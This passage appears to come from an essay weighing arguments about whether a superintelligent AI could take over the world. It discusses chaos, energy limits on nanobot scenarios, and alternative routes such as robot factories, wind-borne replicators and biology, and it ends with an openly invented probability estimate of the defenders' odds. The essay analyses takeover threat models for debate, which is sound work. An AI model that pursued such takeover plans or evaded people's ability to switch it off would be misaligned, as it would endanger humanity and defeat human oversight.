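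Chaos is a poor objection to most other routes. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that people live among the same chaotic systems and still carry out plans. To prove that chaos would stop a takeover, someone would have to show that we have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding, and that no plan could avoid or control the unpredictable parts. Control can be surprisingly easy. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough makes it stay upright.

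A planner can also avoid chaos, as Heninger says professional pinball players do by keeping the ball on parts of the board where they can predict its motion. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable AI would likewise choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Building a robot factory is such a plan, because somebody can check the factory every day. Releasing replicators that drift on the wind is another, because its success would not depend on where any particular machine landed.

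### Ruling out a machine and ruling out a result

Proving that one mechanism fails, such as making gold by chemistry, does not rule out reaching the same result by other means. Ruling out the result one mechanism at a time would require a complete list of mechanisms, which nobody can make for an uncontainable agent.

Physics can sometimes rule out a result without a list of the ways to reach it. The substitution post begins with an AI that will "eat the world with nanobots". Taken literally, that would mean pulling the planet apart against its own gravity, which takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take more than 40 million years to supply that much energy. Better nanobots would not reduce the energy required, so an agent could shorten the wait only by finding more energy. If it somehow captured the sun's entire output, it would need about a week.

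The outcomes a defender most needs to prevent take very little energy or material. All the coronavirus particles in the world at the height of the pandemic probably weighed less than ten kilograms. Nobody can calculate the minimum energy needed to kill a civilisation or take control of it, and any such minimum would be far too small to reassure anyone. Even if nanomachines were ruled out completely, the same outcome could therefore still come about by other means.

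Sceptics can fairly object to an argument that survives every refutation by switching to another mechanism. Someone who refutes nanobots may hear that biology would do instead, and then that robots would. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that there is no standard argument for them to answer and no single text that unites their critics. (They founded Mechanize, an AI company that those critics accuse of endangering the world, so they are not neutral.) But a different mechanism can pose a very different threat. An AI that could kill everybody before anyone noticed the danger would leave no chance to respond, while one that must spend years building factories in public would depend on parts that people deliver and power that people can switch off. On the sceptic's reading, ruling out the fast and hidden option therefore helps the defenders a great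 deal, even if the final outcome remains physically possible.

Yudkowsky's side can answer that the table contains only the routes people have listed. A superintelligence might have another route as fast and secret as nanomachines were supposed to be, which would eliminate the defenders' extra chances. This answer is consistent, and the limits above don't rule it out. But an unnamed route is much weaker evidence than the worked example that nanomachines were supposed to provide.

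A rough calculation can combine the two readings. If the AI has only slow and visible routes, and the defenders have three independent chances to stop it, each with even odds, they win 88 per cent of the time. If there is also a 20 per cent probability that the AI has an unlisted option that gives them no chance, they win 70 per cent of the time, and at a 50 per cent probability they win 44 per cent of the time. These inputs are invented, but the disagreement is over the probability of such an option. The sceptic thinks it is small once the best-known example has failed, while Yudkowsky thinks it stays large for any mind far beyond our own.
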